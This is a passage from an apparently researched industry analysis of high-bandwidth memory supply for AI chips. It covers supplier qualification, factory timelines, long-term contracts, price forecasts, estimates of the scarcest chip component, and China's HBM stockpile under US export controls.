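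A company can have working factories and still be unable to sell HBM to NVIDIA, the largest buyer, as happened to Samsung. Samsung announced a twelve-high HBM3E stack in February 2024. That May, Reuters reported that Samsung's HBM had failed NVIDIA's tests because of heat and power consumption, while Samsung said its testing with customers was going smoothly. Korean newspapers reported in September 2025 that the twelve-high version had passed, about 19 months after the announcement.

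Before buying HBM in volume, a chip designer tests whether a supplier's stacks work with its own processor, a process called qualification. Engineers typically measure speed, heat, power use and errors, first on the stack alone and then in a complete package, and run samples under stress for weeks to find early failures.

Failing a customer's tests can delay a supplier by many months. It may have to change the design or the manufacturing process, start new wafers, wait about three months for them, stack the dies and repeat the tests. Meanwhile, its factory may be producing stacks that meet the JEDEC standard but that the customer won't accept.

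The supplier can sell to another customer in the meantime, as Samsung did when it supplied HBM3E for AMD's MI350 series. It can also switch wafers to ordinary DRAM if it does so early enough. Finished HBM dies are harder to reuse because their connections don't fit ordinary memory modules. The HBM available for a particular chip can therefore be temporarily well below what the world's factories could make.

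Passing, by contrast, adds usable supply without a new factory. Seok (2026) reports that Samsung expected its HBM sales to more than triple in 2026. That growth includes new output, higher prices and Samsung's recovery from its earlier failure. The recovery can happen only once, so the tripling is a poor basis for predicting growth in later years.

Samsung regained a strong position with HBM4, which it began shipping in February 2026. In April it predicted that HBM4 would make up more than half of its HBM revenue from the third quarter. The actual share was about 60%, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*, and HBM4 revenue had more than tripled in one quarter. If revenue from older HBM had stayed level, Samsung's total HBM revenue would have grown by at least two thirds. The real increase was probably smaller, because production was moving from the older products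 to HBM4.

Samsung also says that by the third quarter its share of the HBM market had caught up with its share of the whole DRAM market, a goal it had set for the second half of the year. It plans to begin mass production of HBM4E in the first half of 2027 and increase output in the second half.

Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026) reports that Samsung's semiconductor division earned an operating profit of 106.5 trillion won on revenue of 147.1 trillion won in the third quarter. Samsung has sold all the HBM it plans to make in 2027 at its target prices, and customers are still asking for more. It has long-term memory agreements with ten large customers and is negotiating with another ten. Some of these companies make phones, cars or network equipment, so the agreements don't reflect demand for HBM alone.

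Samsung's capital spending for 2026 comes to 84.4 trillion won, including 76.8 trillion won for semiconductors. The semiconductor figure covers contract chipmaking as well as memory, and Samsung doesn't report HBM spending separately.

Samsung's largest memory expansion is at Pyeongtaek, south of Seoul. In November 2025 the company restarted work on a fifth plant there, P5, which it plans to start operating in 2028. Seok notes that Samsung gave no figures for the scale or timing of its added capacity on its April 2026 call. Seok adds that extra DRAM wafers alone aren't enough to raise HBM output, because HBM assembly lines take additional time to prepare.

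Samsung gave another reason new factories may add less HBM than their size suggests. HBM4E and HBM5 have larger dies than earlier generations and need more steps to make their metal wiring. This agrees with Micron's expectation that the trade ratio will rise. SK Hynix told investors in October that supply does not grow in proportion to investment or the number of factories.

### Micron

Micron's latest results cover the three months to September 3, 2026, the last quarter of its fiscal year. Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026) reports revenue of $54.2 billion, up 31% from the previous quarter. DRAM revenue rose 27%, with prices up by a high-teens percentage and bit shipments by only a mid-single-digit percentage.

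Micron said on its earnings call that HBM revenue had grown faster than total revenue, which implies a rise of more than 31% in one quarter (translated in 鲍, 2026, *美光电话会*). Price increases probably explain less of this rise than they do for other memory, because Micron had settled prices and volumes for its 2026 HBM by December 2025, according to MarketBeat's *Micron Technology Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). The rise probably came mainly from selling more HBM and from replacing HBM3E with more expensive HBM4, which Micron has been shipping for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin systems since March 2026 (S&P Global, 2026).

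Micron has agreements for most of the HBM it will supply in 2027, at much higher prices than in 2026. Customers have committed to buy more than 75% of its total output for that year. Micron is also working with NVIDIA on NVHBM, a customised version of HBM4E. Custom stacks could make qualification more important, because a supplier that failed one customer's tests might not be able to sell the stacks to anyone else.

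On its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call* in December 2025, Micron estimated that the HBM market would grow from about $35 billion in 2025 to about $100 billion in 2028, or roughly 40% a year. The market would reach $100 billion two years earlier than Micron had previously forecast. The estimate measures spending, so it would overstate the growth in output if prices rose. If the price per gigabyte rose by half over those three years, the number of gigabytes sold would not quite double.

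Micron's first new factory in Idaho, ID1, should begin producing wafers in mid-2027, and a second, ID2, in late 2028. Its site at Tongluo in Taiwan should ship meaningful amounts from mid-2027. Its HBM assembly plant in Singapore should begin output in early 2027, and work on the plant's cleanroom is ahead of schedule.

Micron broke ground in its latest quarter on an expansion of its DRAM factory in Hiroshima, Japan, and expects first output in the second half of 2028. Its first factory in New York should follow in 2030. Micron says the Hiroshima site will support the move to newer DRAM processes. These need more steps and equipment, so some of the added space may be needed just to process the current number of wafers.

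The company expects to spend about $25 billion on construction and equipment in the first half of fiscal 2027, and more in the second half. Most of the increase will pay for buildings, so it will add little output in the near term.

### The three makers compared

The market shares below are TrendForce's estimates. The long-term agreements and capital spending cover more than HBM.

| | SK Hynix | Samsung | Micron |
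|---|---|---|---|
| HBM share, late 2025 | Over half | About a quarter | About a quarter |
| Latest quarterly revenue | $78 billion | $110 billion (semiconductors) | $54 billion |
| HBM in volume production | HBM3E and HBM4 | HBM4, about 60% of HBM revenue | HBM4, shipping since March |
| HBM for 2027 | Prices and volumes agreed | Sold out | Mostly agreed |
| Long-term agreements | 14 customers, over half of 2027–28 capacity | 10 customers, 10 more in talks | 26 agreements, over 35% of revenue through 2030 |
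| Capital spending | At least $30 billion in 2026 | About $57 billion on semiconductors in 2026 | About $25 billion from September 2026 to early March 2027 |

All three makers have the money to expand. Samsung's semiconductor division earned more in the third quarter than it plans to invest in all of 2026, and Micron generated $33 billion more from operations in one quarter than it invested. Building factories and installing equipment still takes years.

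Profits also affect how much existing capacity the makers give to HBM. Samsung said in April 2026 that ordinary DRAM had become more profitable than HBM because its prices had risen so fast early that year. HBM prices couldn't keep up because suppliers and customers negotiate them once a year, but ordinary DRAM prices every quarter. This weakened the incentive to move wafers to HBM during 2026. All three companies expect or report that the gap is narrowing with the prices agreed for 2027, so they may be more willing to move wafers then.

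### When the new factories will add HBM

| Site | Maker | Use | Planned date |
|---|---|---|---|
| M15X, Cheongju | SK Hynix | DRAM for HBM4 | Full capacity by end of 2026 |
| Singapore | Micron | HBM assembly | First output in early 2027 |
| Yongin, first phase | SK Hynix | DRAM | Full operation in 2027 |
| ID1, Idaho | Micron | DRAM | First wafers in mid-2027 |
| Tongluo, Taiwan | Micron | DRAM | Meaningful shipments in mid-2027 |
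| P5, Pyeongtaek | Samsung | Memory | 2028, as planned in late 2025 |
| Hiroshima | Micron | DRAM on newer processes | Second half of 2028 |
| ID2, Idaho | Micron | DRAM | First wafers in late 2028 |
| New York | Micron | DRAM | First wafers in 2030 |

Micron told investors that a new plant usually takes several quarters after its first wafer output to contribute significantly to memory supply. On that schedule, its ID1 plant would do so in 2028, and any HBM made from ID1 wafers would reach data centres later.

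The HBM that AI companies receive in 2027 will therefore come mostly from factories that are already running, including M15X, with a smaller amount from Yongin. The makers can still increase output that year by raising yields, adding assembly equipment and shifting wafers from other DRAM to HBM. New factories should contribute more from 2028.

These dates do not indicate how many wafers each site will produce or how many of them will go to HBM. A large new DRAM plant might make mainly DDR5, or it might take over DDR5 production from an older plant that then switches to HBM. Counting the announced sites would therefore not give a reliable figure for HBM capacity.

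Construction and production schedules have changed in both directions. Micron announced its New York site in 2022 and planned to start construction in 2024, but it didn't break ground until January 2026. In September 2025, Micron expected the first wafers from ID1 in the second half of 2027, according to its *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025). By December it had moved the date up to mid-2027, and it gave the same date in September 2026. M15X also opened early. High prices give makers a strong reason to hurry, so announced dates will not necessarily slip. Dates for factories that are nearly finished are more reliable than dates for sites where construction has barely begun.

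### What "sold out" means

A maker that calls its HBM sold out means that customers have agreed to take its planned output for a given period. The claim does not show how much more they would have bought, or whether they would still want it at a higher price.

In an October 2025 report on SK Hynix's results, the Korean site asiae.co.kr said the company's HBM had been sold out since 2023. Supply may still have grown quickly, because a maker can double its production and sell all of it.

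Suppliers negotiate HBM contracts a year ahead because they need time to prepare their assembly lines, which makes a report that output is "sold out" less informative. A maker that has sold its 2027 output by October 2026 may partly be following this normal schedule. Selling several years ahead is more unusual and better evidence of a shortage.

SK Hynix's statement that requests exceed twice its supply needs similar caution. A customer that fears a shortage may ask the three makers for more in total than it needs, expecting each to deliver only part of its order. If a company needs 100 units and asks each maker for 60, its requests total 180 and overstate its demand by 80%.

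HBM makers benefit when customers and investors believe that memory is scarce. Customers who expect a long shortage accept higher prices and longer contracts, and investors may pay more for the shares. Reported revenue and contract totals are fairly reliable, because officers of listed companies can face legal trouble for giving investors false figures. General statements that demand is very strong are much harder to check.

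News reports can make company claims sound firmer than they were. HardverFokusz.hu's *Rekordbevételt ért el a Samsung 2026 harmadik negyedévében* (2026) states that Samsung's ten agreements cover 60–70% of its production capacity, but according to 권's fuller account of the call, that range is Samsung's target for 2030.

Investors have not fully accepted the makers' optimism. Even after SK Hynix reported record results, its shares were just over 50% below their mid-year peak. Ganglani attributes the fall in AI-related shares to doubts about returns and to delays in building data centres, which investors fear will slow AI spending. Such delays could make buildings or electricity the binding constraint even while HBM remained sold out, because customers could keep buying memory for chips they had nowhere to install.

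### Contracts and deposits

Micron's 26 long-term agreements are take-or-pay contracts, which require a customer to pay for an agreed amount even if it no longer wants the memory. Customers have committed $32 billion under these agreements, mostly as cash deposits. SK Hynix's agreements also include deposits. A company inflating its orders to get a better place in the queue would be less willing to accept such terms.

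The deposits also give the makers money for expansion. Micron's deposits total more than half a year of its planned capital spending. But Micron already has more cash than it needs for its current plans, so the deposits probably help mainly by reducing the risk of building a factory for customers who later cancel. This could lead the makers to start more factories, although the extra memory would still take years to arrive.

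In *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*, Hsiao (2026) argues that long-term contracts are, for now, replacing the memory industry's usual booms and crashes. Makers used to expand together when prices were high, then suffer when all the new factories opened at once. Contracts could reduce that risk, but how much depends on their terms.

Micron has about $150 billion in contracted sales still to deliver under its customer agreements, and the $32 billion in customer commitments equals about a fifth of that. It expects the agreements to provide more than 35% of its revenue through 2030. If revenue stayed at the $61.5 billion per quarter that Micron forecasts for the autumn, 35% of the total through 2030 would be about $370 billion, well over twice the contracted amount.

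Flexible prices probably explain much of this difference. About three quarters of the expected revenue from the agreements has a defined pricing framework, usually with a minimum and a maximum. The two sides regularly negotiate the rest at market prices. Customers have therefore promised to buy the memory, but not to keep paying 2026 prices for it. In a slump, Micron could sell the agreed volume and still earn much less than it does now.

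These contracts are good evidence that large customers expect memory to stay scarce, but weaker evidence about HBM in particular, because they also cover ordinary DRAM and flash. The move to eight-high stacks is more specific to HBM.

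## Cost and price data on the scarcest part of an AI chip

HBM can be sold out even when something else limits AI chip production. Chip designers also need processor dies, which TSMC makes on its most advanced lines, and packaging to join those dies to the memory. Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's supply of each part goes into AI chips and concluded that memory and packaging were the main limits in 2025.

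### How much of each part AI chips use

Epoch starts with the number of chips that NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon sold or installed, which it infers mostly from company revenue and estimated prices. For NVIDIA and AMD, it adds the parts and unsold chips in their inventories. It then multiplies the number of chips of each type by the parts each chip needs, allowing for dies and packages that fail, and divides the total by the estimated world supply.

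TSMC makes a processor die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before shipment. Epoch therefore compares chips shipped in 2025 with processor wafers made from about September 2024 to August 2025, and uses a later period for packaging and HBM.

| Part | Basis for the supply estimate | Supply for 2025's chips | Share used by the four designers |
|---|---|---|---|
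| Processor wafers (3–5 nm) | TSMC's revenue and wafer prices, scaled up for other makers | 3.2–3.5 million wafers | About 12% |
| Packaging (CoWoS) | Outside estimates of monthly capacity | 580,000–625,000 wafers | Over 90% |
| HBM | Micron's estimates of the market's value | $31.6 billion | Over 90% |

Many of the inputs, including yields, wafer prices and HBM prices, are uncertain. Epoch gives each one a range, picks a random value from every range and calculates the shares. It repeats this many times and reports the median with a 90% interval. The HBM result depends heavily on Micron's estimate of the market's size. If the market was actually 10% larger, a calculated share of 95% should have been 86%.

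The scarcest part of an AI chip has shifted from packaging to memory, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). In late 2024 and early 2025, the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging output. TSMC then almost doubled its capacity during 2025, and the designers' share fell to 80–85%. In the second half of 2025 they used almost all of the HBM supply, because US export controls had cut off Chinese buyers and because the designers were making more chips with a lot of memory. Epoch expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. It also expects processor wafers to become a more serious limit over the next few years, as chips such as Rubin move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process.

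Epoch has also estimated what the four designers spend on each part. Each end of the ranges below combines one extreme of that part's cost with the opposite extreme of every other part's cost.

| Part | Share of cost, early 2024 | Range | Share of cost, late 2025 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 52% | 42–62% | 63% | 54–73% |
| Processor dies | 14% | 10–20% | 13% | 9–19% |
| Packaging | 19% | 12–27% | 15% | 9–22% |
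| Other parts | 15% | 11–21% | 10% | 7–12% |

The two ranges for HBM's share overlap, so in the most extreme case the share might not have risen at all. If only the cost of HBM varies, the ranges narrow to 48–56% and 60–67% and no longer overlap. Epoch AI puts total spending on parts at about $22 billion in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, with HBM accounting for roughly $20 billion of the increase. Its share of the total implies that HBM spending grew from about $12 billion to $32 billion.

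### Why a high share doesn't prove a shortage

Nearly all HBM goes into AI chips because it has few other uses. If the three makers doubled their output and prices collapsed, AI chips would probably still use more than 90% of it. Similarly, the four designers still used 80–85% of CoWoS packaging capacity after packaging had stopped being the main bottleneck.

The low share for processor wafers is more informative. Phones, computers and network equipment use most of these wafers, so AI chip designers could get more of them by outbidding other customers. Epoch therefore calls processor wafers a softer constraint.

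Cost shares are also a weak measure of scarcity. HBM's share of a chip's cost rises when designers put more memory on each chip, even if memory is easy to buy. NVIDIA's B300, for example, has about twice as much HBM as the H200. A shortage of a part that costs very little can also stop production.

Prices are a better test of which part is scarcest, because buyers who are short of one part should bid up its price. But HBM contracts usually fix the price for a year, so a shortage can take many months to raise it.

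### What buyers pay for HBM

The industry quotes HBM prices per gigabit (Gb), which is an eighth of a gigabyte. Many of the public figures come from one Taiwanese research firm, TrendForce, even when news reports credit someone else. For instance, *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027* (Hart, 2026) attributes a forecast of a 121% price rise to the Korea Economic Daily, but TrendForce had published the same figure in September.

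TrendForce told a conference in Seoul in November 2026 that the average HBM price would rise from $1.67 per Gb in 2026 to $3.70 in 2027, according to Sean (2026), in *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*. For HBM4 alone, it gave prices of at least $2.05 per Gb in 2026 and $3 to $5.50 in 2027, as reported by 장 (2026), in *HBM4 가격, 내년 2배 껑충…삼성·SK AI 메모리 사업 '청신호'*. At these HBM4 prices, the eight stacks on a Rubin chip would cost at least $4,700 in 2026 and $6,900 to $12,700 in 2027.

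Part of the increase in the average price comes from a shift toward HBM4. TrendForce expects HBM4 to grow from 31% of shipments in 2026 to 51% in 2027, when it would bring in nearly 60% of HBM revenue. That implies an HBM4 price of about $4.35 per Gb, while TrendForce expects HBM3E to cost $2.30 to $2.50. If HBM4's share stayed at its 2026 level and all other HBM sold at the HBM3E price, the average would still rise 80%, to about $3.00. Higher prices for the same products therefore account for roughly two thirds of the forecast increase.

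Other forecasts for 2027 vary widely. In August, mt.co.kr (2026) reported a Goldman Sachs forecast of $17 per gigabyte, and *NVIDIA’s Reported 15% Server Hike Boosts Samsung, SK hynix* (TrendForce News, 2026) reported one from UBS. *삼성전자 HBM, 내년 '1위' 올라서나…10월 가격 협상도 주도* (권, 2026) gives TrendForce's October figures. Goldman Sachs gave its later estimate in a report on a webinar with TrendForce that month.

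| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | Rise in average HBM price, 2026 to 2027 | Price in 2027 (per Gb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | August | 44% | $2.13 |
| UBS | August | 79% | Not given |
| TrendForce | October | 121% | $3.84 |
| Goldman Sachs | October | 100–160% for the main suppliers | Not given |
| TrendForce | November | 122% | $3.70 |

Goldman's August forecast valued the 2027 HBM market at $116 billion, while TrendForce put it above $200 billion. Dividing each value by that forecast's price per GB gives about 6.8 billion GB in both cases, so the forecasts differed almost entirely on price.

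The makers had agreed many of their 2027 prices by the autumn but kept them secret. 권 reports that Samsung was getting from about $4 to the high $4s per Gb for HBM4, while some of SK Hynix's HBM4 had risen to just over $3. 박 (2026) reports in *HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다* that the investment bank Cantor heard higher figures for SK Hynix at a trade fair in August: $4 for NVIDIA, $4.50 for Broadcom and $5 for AMD. Neither company has confirmed these prices, but all are far above $2.05.

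IntuitionLabs' *HBM, DRAM & AI Demand* (2026) reports that a 36 GB HBM3E stack cost about $2,100 for immediate delivery in September 2026, five to seven times the $300 to $400 price under long-term contracts. The higher price is weak evidence of what HBM is worth to large customers, because the makers sell nearly all of it under contract and a few desperate buyers can set the price of the rest.

### Why ordinary DRAM affects the price of HBM

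The opportunity cost of an HBM wafer is the revenue the memory maker could have earned by using it for ordinary DRAM. At a trade ratio of three, a wafer yields a third as many bits of HBM as of ordinary DRAM, so HBM has to sell for three times as much per bit to bring in the same revenue, and for more than that to cover the extra cost of stacking.

Until 2025 HBM easily met that standard. According to Hart, TrendForce put the price of HBM3E at four to five times that of server DDR5 and expected the multiple to fall to between one and two by the end of 2026. At a trade ratio of three, revenue from an HBM wafer would drop from 1.3–1.7 times that of a DDR5 wafer to between one third and two thirds of it.

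DRAMeXchange's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) reports TrendForce's estimate that DDR5 server modules overtook HBM in both revenue per wafer and profitability in the first quarter of 2026. TrendForce had predicted the change in profitability the previous October in *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025). By mid-2026, HBM was selling at close to the same price as conventional DRAM, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026*. In August, the Korean outlet Bloter estimated that HBM's profitability was about 40 percentage points below DDR5's, TrendForce News reports.

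Ordinary DRAM prices rose much faster than analysts expected. In January, *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher* (Jishnu and Ansari, 2026) reported average forecasts of a 54% to 116% rise for all of 2026, depending on the maker, but contract prices rose by 93–98% in the first quarter alone. The table gives TrendForce's figures, taken from IntuitionLabs, Hart, DRAMeXchange's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) and EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). All the figures but the first are forecasts.

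| Quarter | Rise in ordinary DRAM prices from the quarter before |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2026 | 93–98% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 58–63% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 13–18% |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 10–15% |
| First quarter of 2027 | 5–10% |
| Second quarter of 2027 | 3–8% |
| Third quarter of 2027 | 0–5% |
| Fourth quarter of 2027 | 0–5% |

At the midpoint of each range, prices roughly quadruple over 2026. DRAMeXchange's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026) notes that some large American cloud companies have contracts that limit how much suppliers can charge them, so the later slowdown in price increases doesn't necessarily mean that DRAM is becoming easier to buy.

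HBM prices couldn't keep up with DDR5 prices in 2026 because customers had negotiated them too early. NVIDIA opened talks in May 2025, when buyers had the stronger position, and the first HBM3E prices for 2026 were well below 2025 prices, according to TrendForce (2025). Samsung and SK Hynix later raised their 2026 HBM3E prices by nearly 20%, but DDR5 prices rose much more.

### Scarce wafers or scarce stacking lines?

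A shortage of either stacking lines or DRAM wafers could make HBM expensive. If stacking lines were scarce, an HBM wafer would earn more than a DDR5 wafer, because makers couldn't turn more of their DRAM wafers into HBM to take advantage of the higher price. If DRAM wafers were scarce, ordinary DRAM would be expensive too, and the price of HBM would tend to rise until both kinds of wafer were about equally profitable.

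The forecasts for 2027 fit a shortage of wafers better. In them, HBM's price rises 2.2-fold, while ordinary DRAM averages about 14% above its late-2026 price. If HBM costs 1.5 times as much per bit as DDR5 at the end of 2026, the middle of TrendForce's range, it would then cost 2.9 times as much per bit as ordinary DRAM, almost exactly enough to match ordinary DRAM's revenue per wafer. If the two started at the same price, as in TechInsights' estimate, HBM would reach only 1.9 times ordinary DRAM's price per bit and still earn less per wafer. TrendForce's *HBM 2027 Contract Talks Stalled as Prices and Demand Surge* (2026) reports that suppliers were asking for large increases to bring the two into line.

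NVIDIA is also struggling to buy other memory, which supports the same conclusion. The main processor in a Vera Rubin system uses low-power DRAM, similar to the memory in phones. TrendForce estimates that the big suppliers can meet only about 60% of NVIDIA's need for it, and NVIDIA has halved the amount on each module. This memory doesn't use HBM's stacking lines, so a shortage of those lines can't explain why it is scarce.

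Stacking still matters for the newest products. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) attributes NVIDIA's interest in using less memory in Rubin Ultra to both the shortage of DRAM wafers and doubts about twelve-high HBM4E stacks.

If wafers are the scarce input, HBM supply is less of a constraint than Epoch's figure of over 90% suggests. TrendForce estimates that HBM used about 18% of the three makers' DRAM wafers at the end of 2025 and will use 22% at the end of 2026. AI companies can therefore outbid phone and computer makers for DRAM wafers, just as they can for processor wafers. This can't happen quickly, because the memory makers need time to add stacking equipment and process the wafers, and in 2026 they earned more from a DDR5 wafer than from an HBM wafer.

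Cost may also explain NVIDIA's interest in shorter stacks. TrendForce expects eight-high HBM to cost 10–20% more per gigabyte than twelve-high, because each stack needs a base die however much memory it holds (박, 2026, *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토*). But a chip with eight-high stacks has a third less memory, so its total memory cost would still fall by about 20–27%. NVIDIA might therefore choose them even if it could get enough of the taller ones.

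Cantor's contacts instead described a shortage, saying NVIDIA wanted to stretch its HBM supply to keep shipping about 15 million processors. TrendForce says NVIDIA's first priority for Rubin Ultra is faster memory pins, and its second is more processors. NVIDIA may have all of these motives, so its interest in shorter stacks is weaker evidence of an HBM shortage than it first appears.

### The case for processors and packaging

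TSMC's advanced lines were also full in 2026. In June, TrendForce News reported that TSMC's capacity at 5/4 nanometres and below would stay fully used through the end of the year, and that the company had raised its prices for these processes. Son In-jun, an analyst at Eugene Investment & Securities, said in October that TSMC could not take all its orders and that some were going to Intel and Samsung, according to 권.

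Supply contracts and the time needed to redesign chips weaken Epoch's argument that AI companies can simply outbid other customers for processor wafers. A phone maker with a contract may not give up its wafers at any price during the year. Moving an AI chip from TSMC to another manufacturer usually means redesigning it, which can take a year or more. Even so, AI chips used such a small share of these wafers in 2025 that TSMC could greatly increase AI chip output by shifting a modest part of its capacity from other products as contracts end.

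Packaging could also limit production again. Hart cites reporting from April that CoWoS capacity was fully booked until at least mid-2027. But TrendForce expects packaging capacity to grow by 83% by the end of 2027, from 150,000 to 275,000 wafers a month, and Samsung and SK Hynix's capacity for making HBM's through-silicon vias to grow by 42%, from 380,000 to 540,000. Sean concludes that memory will be the tighter limit in 2027.

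Growth rates alone can't show which part is scarcest, because the part whose supply is growing fastest may have started out scarcest. Newer chips also have larger packages, which use more of each packaging wafer. If NVIDIA stretched its DRAM supply by using shorter memory stacks, it would spread the same memory over more packages and could run short of packaging instead.

### The case for electricity and data centres

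Epoch's figures cover only the parts of a finished chip, so they can't show a shortage of electricity or buildings. Ganglani reported delays in building data centres, which could leave finished chips in storage. More HBM would then only add to the number of idle chips.

Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, said in remarks reported in March 2026 that memory was the current bottleneck and that power had been one too. OpenAI buys both on a huge scale, but one executive's view doesn't describe every operator. NVIDIA's spending also suggests that it expects memory to remain scarce. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the three months to the end of October, mainly because of memory purchases covering several years. NVIDIA probably wouldn't have committed so much if it expected its customers to have nowhere to put the chips. But most of that memory is for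 later years, so the commitments don't rule out a power shortage in 2026.

A power shortage can increase demand for HBM. An operator that can't get more electricity will want more output from each watt, and extra memory can provide this by letting each chip serve larger batches. HBM could therefore be expensive and sold out even where electricity limits the number of chips. Either more HBM per chip or more electricity would then raise output, so neither would be the only binding constraint.

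### Memory prices and AI budgets

High memory prices could also limit how much AI capacity cloud companies can afford to build. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash will take 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while total capital spending grows by 50% in 2027. These figures imply that spending on everything else, including processors and buildings, would fall by about 9% in 2027. That is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's forecast that AI chip shipments will grow by 54%, so the 68% figure is probably too high.

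NVIDIA has absorbed part of the increase and is passing on the rest. The Korean news agency Newspim reports that NVIDIA expects its gross margin to fall to 71–72% in its fourth quarter as memory costs rise. NVIDIA reportedly plans to raise the prices of its Vera Rubin and Grace Blackwell servers by more than 15% in early 2027. If customers still buy as many servers at those prices, higher HBM prices will mostly move money from AI companies to memory makers. If they buy fewer, higher HBM prices will reduce the number of AI chips in use, even though memory makers could have supplied more HBM.

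## China's AI chip output after HBM exports were restricted

In December 2024 the United States stopped most sales of HBM to China, whose AI chipmakers had depended on Korean memory. If HBM supply limits AI chip production, China's output should have fallen, or at least grown more slowly, once its stock of foreign memory ran low.

### What the rule covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, announced the rule on December 2 and required full compliance by December 31. The rule restricts HBM more advanced than HBM2E, according to SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025). For older HBM, the restrictions depend on the buyer and the intended use, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* explains. An AI chip designer such as Huawei could therefore lose access to HBM2E as well.

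AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) describes several gaps in the US rule restricting HBM exports. The rule covers separate stacks but not HBM already mounted in an AI chip. It also restricts chipmaking tools, but not equipment for hybrid bonding, and it exempts Japanese and Dutch firms, which can still sell China older lithography machines. At the same time, Washington added 140 companies to the Entity List, its main trade blacklist, but left out CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, after lobbying by Japan.

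The US has since loosened its policy in two ways. In November 2025, the Bureau suspended for one year a rule that would have extended the blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies. In January 2026, it set terms for exporting NVIDIA's H200, a complete chip with 141 GB of HBM.

### Thirteen million stacks

Chinese companies had plenty of time to prepare because the US government had signalled the controls for nine months. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone. Samsung had HBM to spare because it was struggling to sell to Western chip designers. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis put the total at 13 million stacks, including earlier purchases and other suppliers. That was enough for 1.6 million units of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, which uses eight stacks. AI Frontiers and Epoch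 also use a total of 13 million, but they may have taken it from SemiAnalysis, so the figures may not be independent.

Epoch AI's study of Huawei estimates how much of this memory Huawei had left at the start of 2026. It assumes that each stack held 16 GB and that Huawei got 80% of the stacks, or about 166 million GB. In late 2024 and 2025, Huawei built about 300,000 of its older 910B chips, with 64 GB each, and 610,000 910Cs, with 128 GB each. If a fifth of the chips failed in packaging, production used about 122 million GB. The remaining 45 million GB would be enough for another 280,000 910Cs at the same failure rate.

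Epoch raises this to 430,000 because Huawei probably used some smuggled memory in 2025 and saved part of its stockpile. Patel and colleagues had expected the foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025, but Epoch expects it to run out during 2026.

### Huawei's output in 2025 and 2026

Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and was on course to ship 805,000 in 2025, according to Patel and colleagues. Epoch estimates 800,000 for 2025, and its median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million. The table breaks down Epoch's 2026 total by source of memory.

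| Chip | Likely source of memory | Units in 2026 | Capacity (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Chinese low-power DRAM | 750,000 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM stockpile | 430,000 | 128 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 96 | 4 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 96 | 4 |

On these figures, Huawei's total output nearly doubled, but the number of chips with HBM fell slightly, from about 800,000 to 750,000. All of the growth came from the 950PR, which makes up half of the chips but provides less than a third of their combined bandwidth. Huawei designed it for prefill, which needs less bandwidth than decode.

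Epoch calculated these figures from estimates of memory supply, so they aren't independent evidence that chip output tracked memory supply. The total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, but that was a plan rather than a count of chips shipped.

The type of memory in the 950PR is also uncertain. Huawei says both 950 models use its own HBM, called HiBL 1.0 in the 950PR and HiZQ 2.0 in the 950DT, but has not disclosed who makes it. Epoch infers that HiBL is closer to ordinary low-power DRAM, partly because its bandwidth is low and partly because a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the processor dies to be HBM. Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year* (2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume production, although Huawei was shipping chips with its own HBM. Huawei also plans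 to present an HBM design at a chip conference in February 2027, according to すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026). It would still need a factory able to mass-produce the design.

### CXMT's move from HBM2 to HBM3E

At the start of 2026, CXMT was making HBM2, which Korean companies first produced in 2016. It planned to skip a generation and mass-produce HBM3 that year, and had reportedly delivered samples to Huawei, according to DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap*. Digital Today put the planned volume at 60,000 wafers a month, a fifth of CXMT's capacity.

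The plan was soon delayed to the second half of the year, according to Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) attributed the delay to technical barriers and requirements to use Chinese suppliers. Reuters' *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports* reported that by the end of August CXMT was making small quantities of the next version, HBM3E, and planned to expand production in 2027. Alibaba's chip unit and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, were testing the HBM3E.

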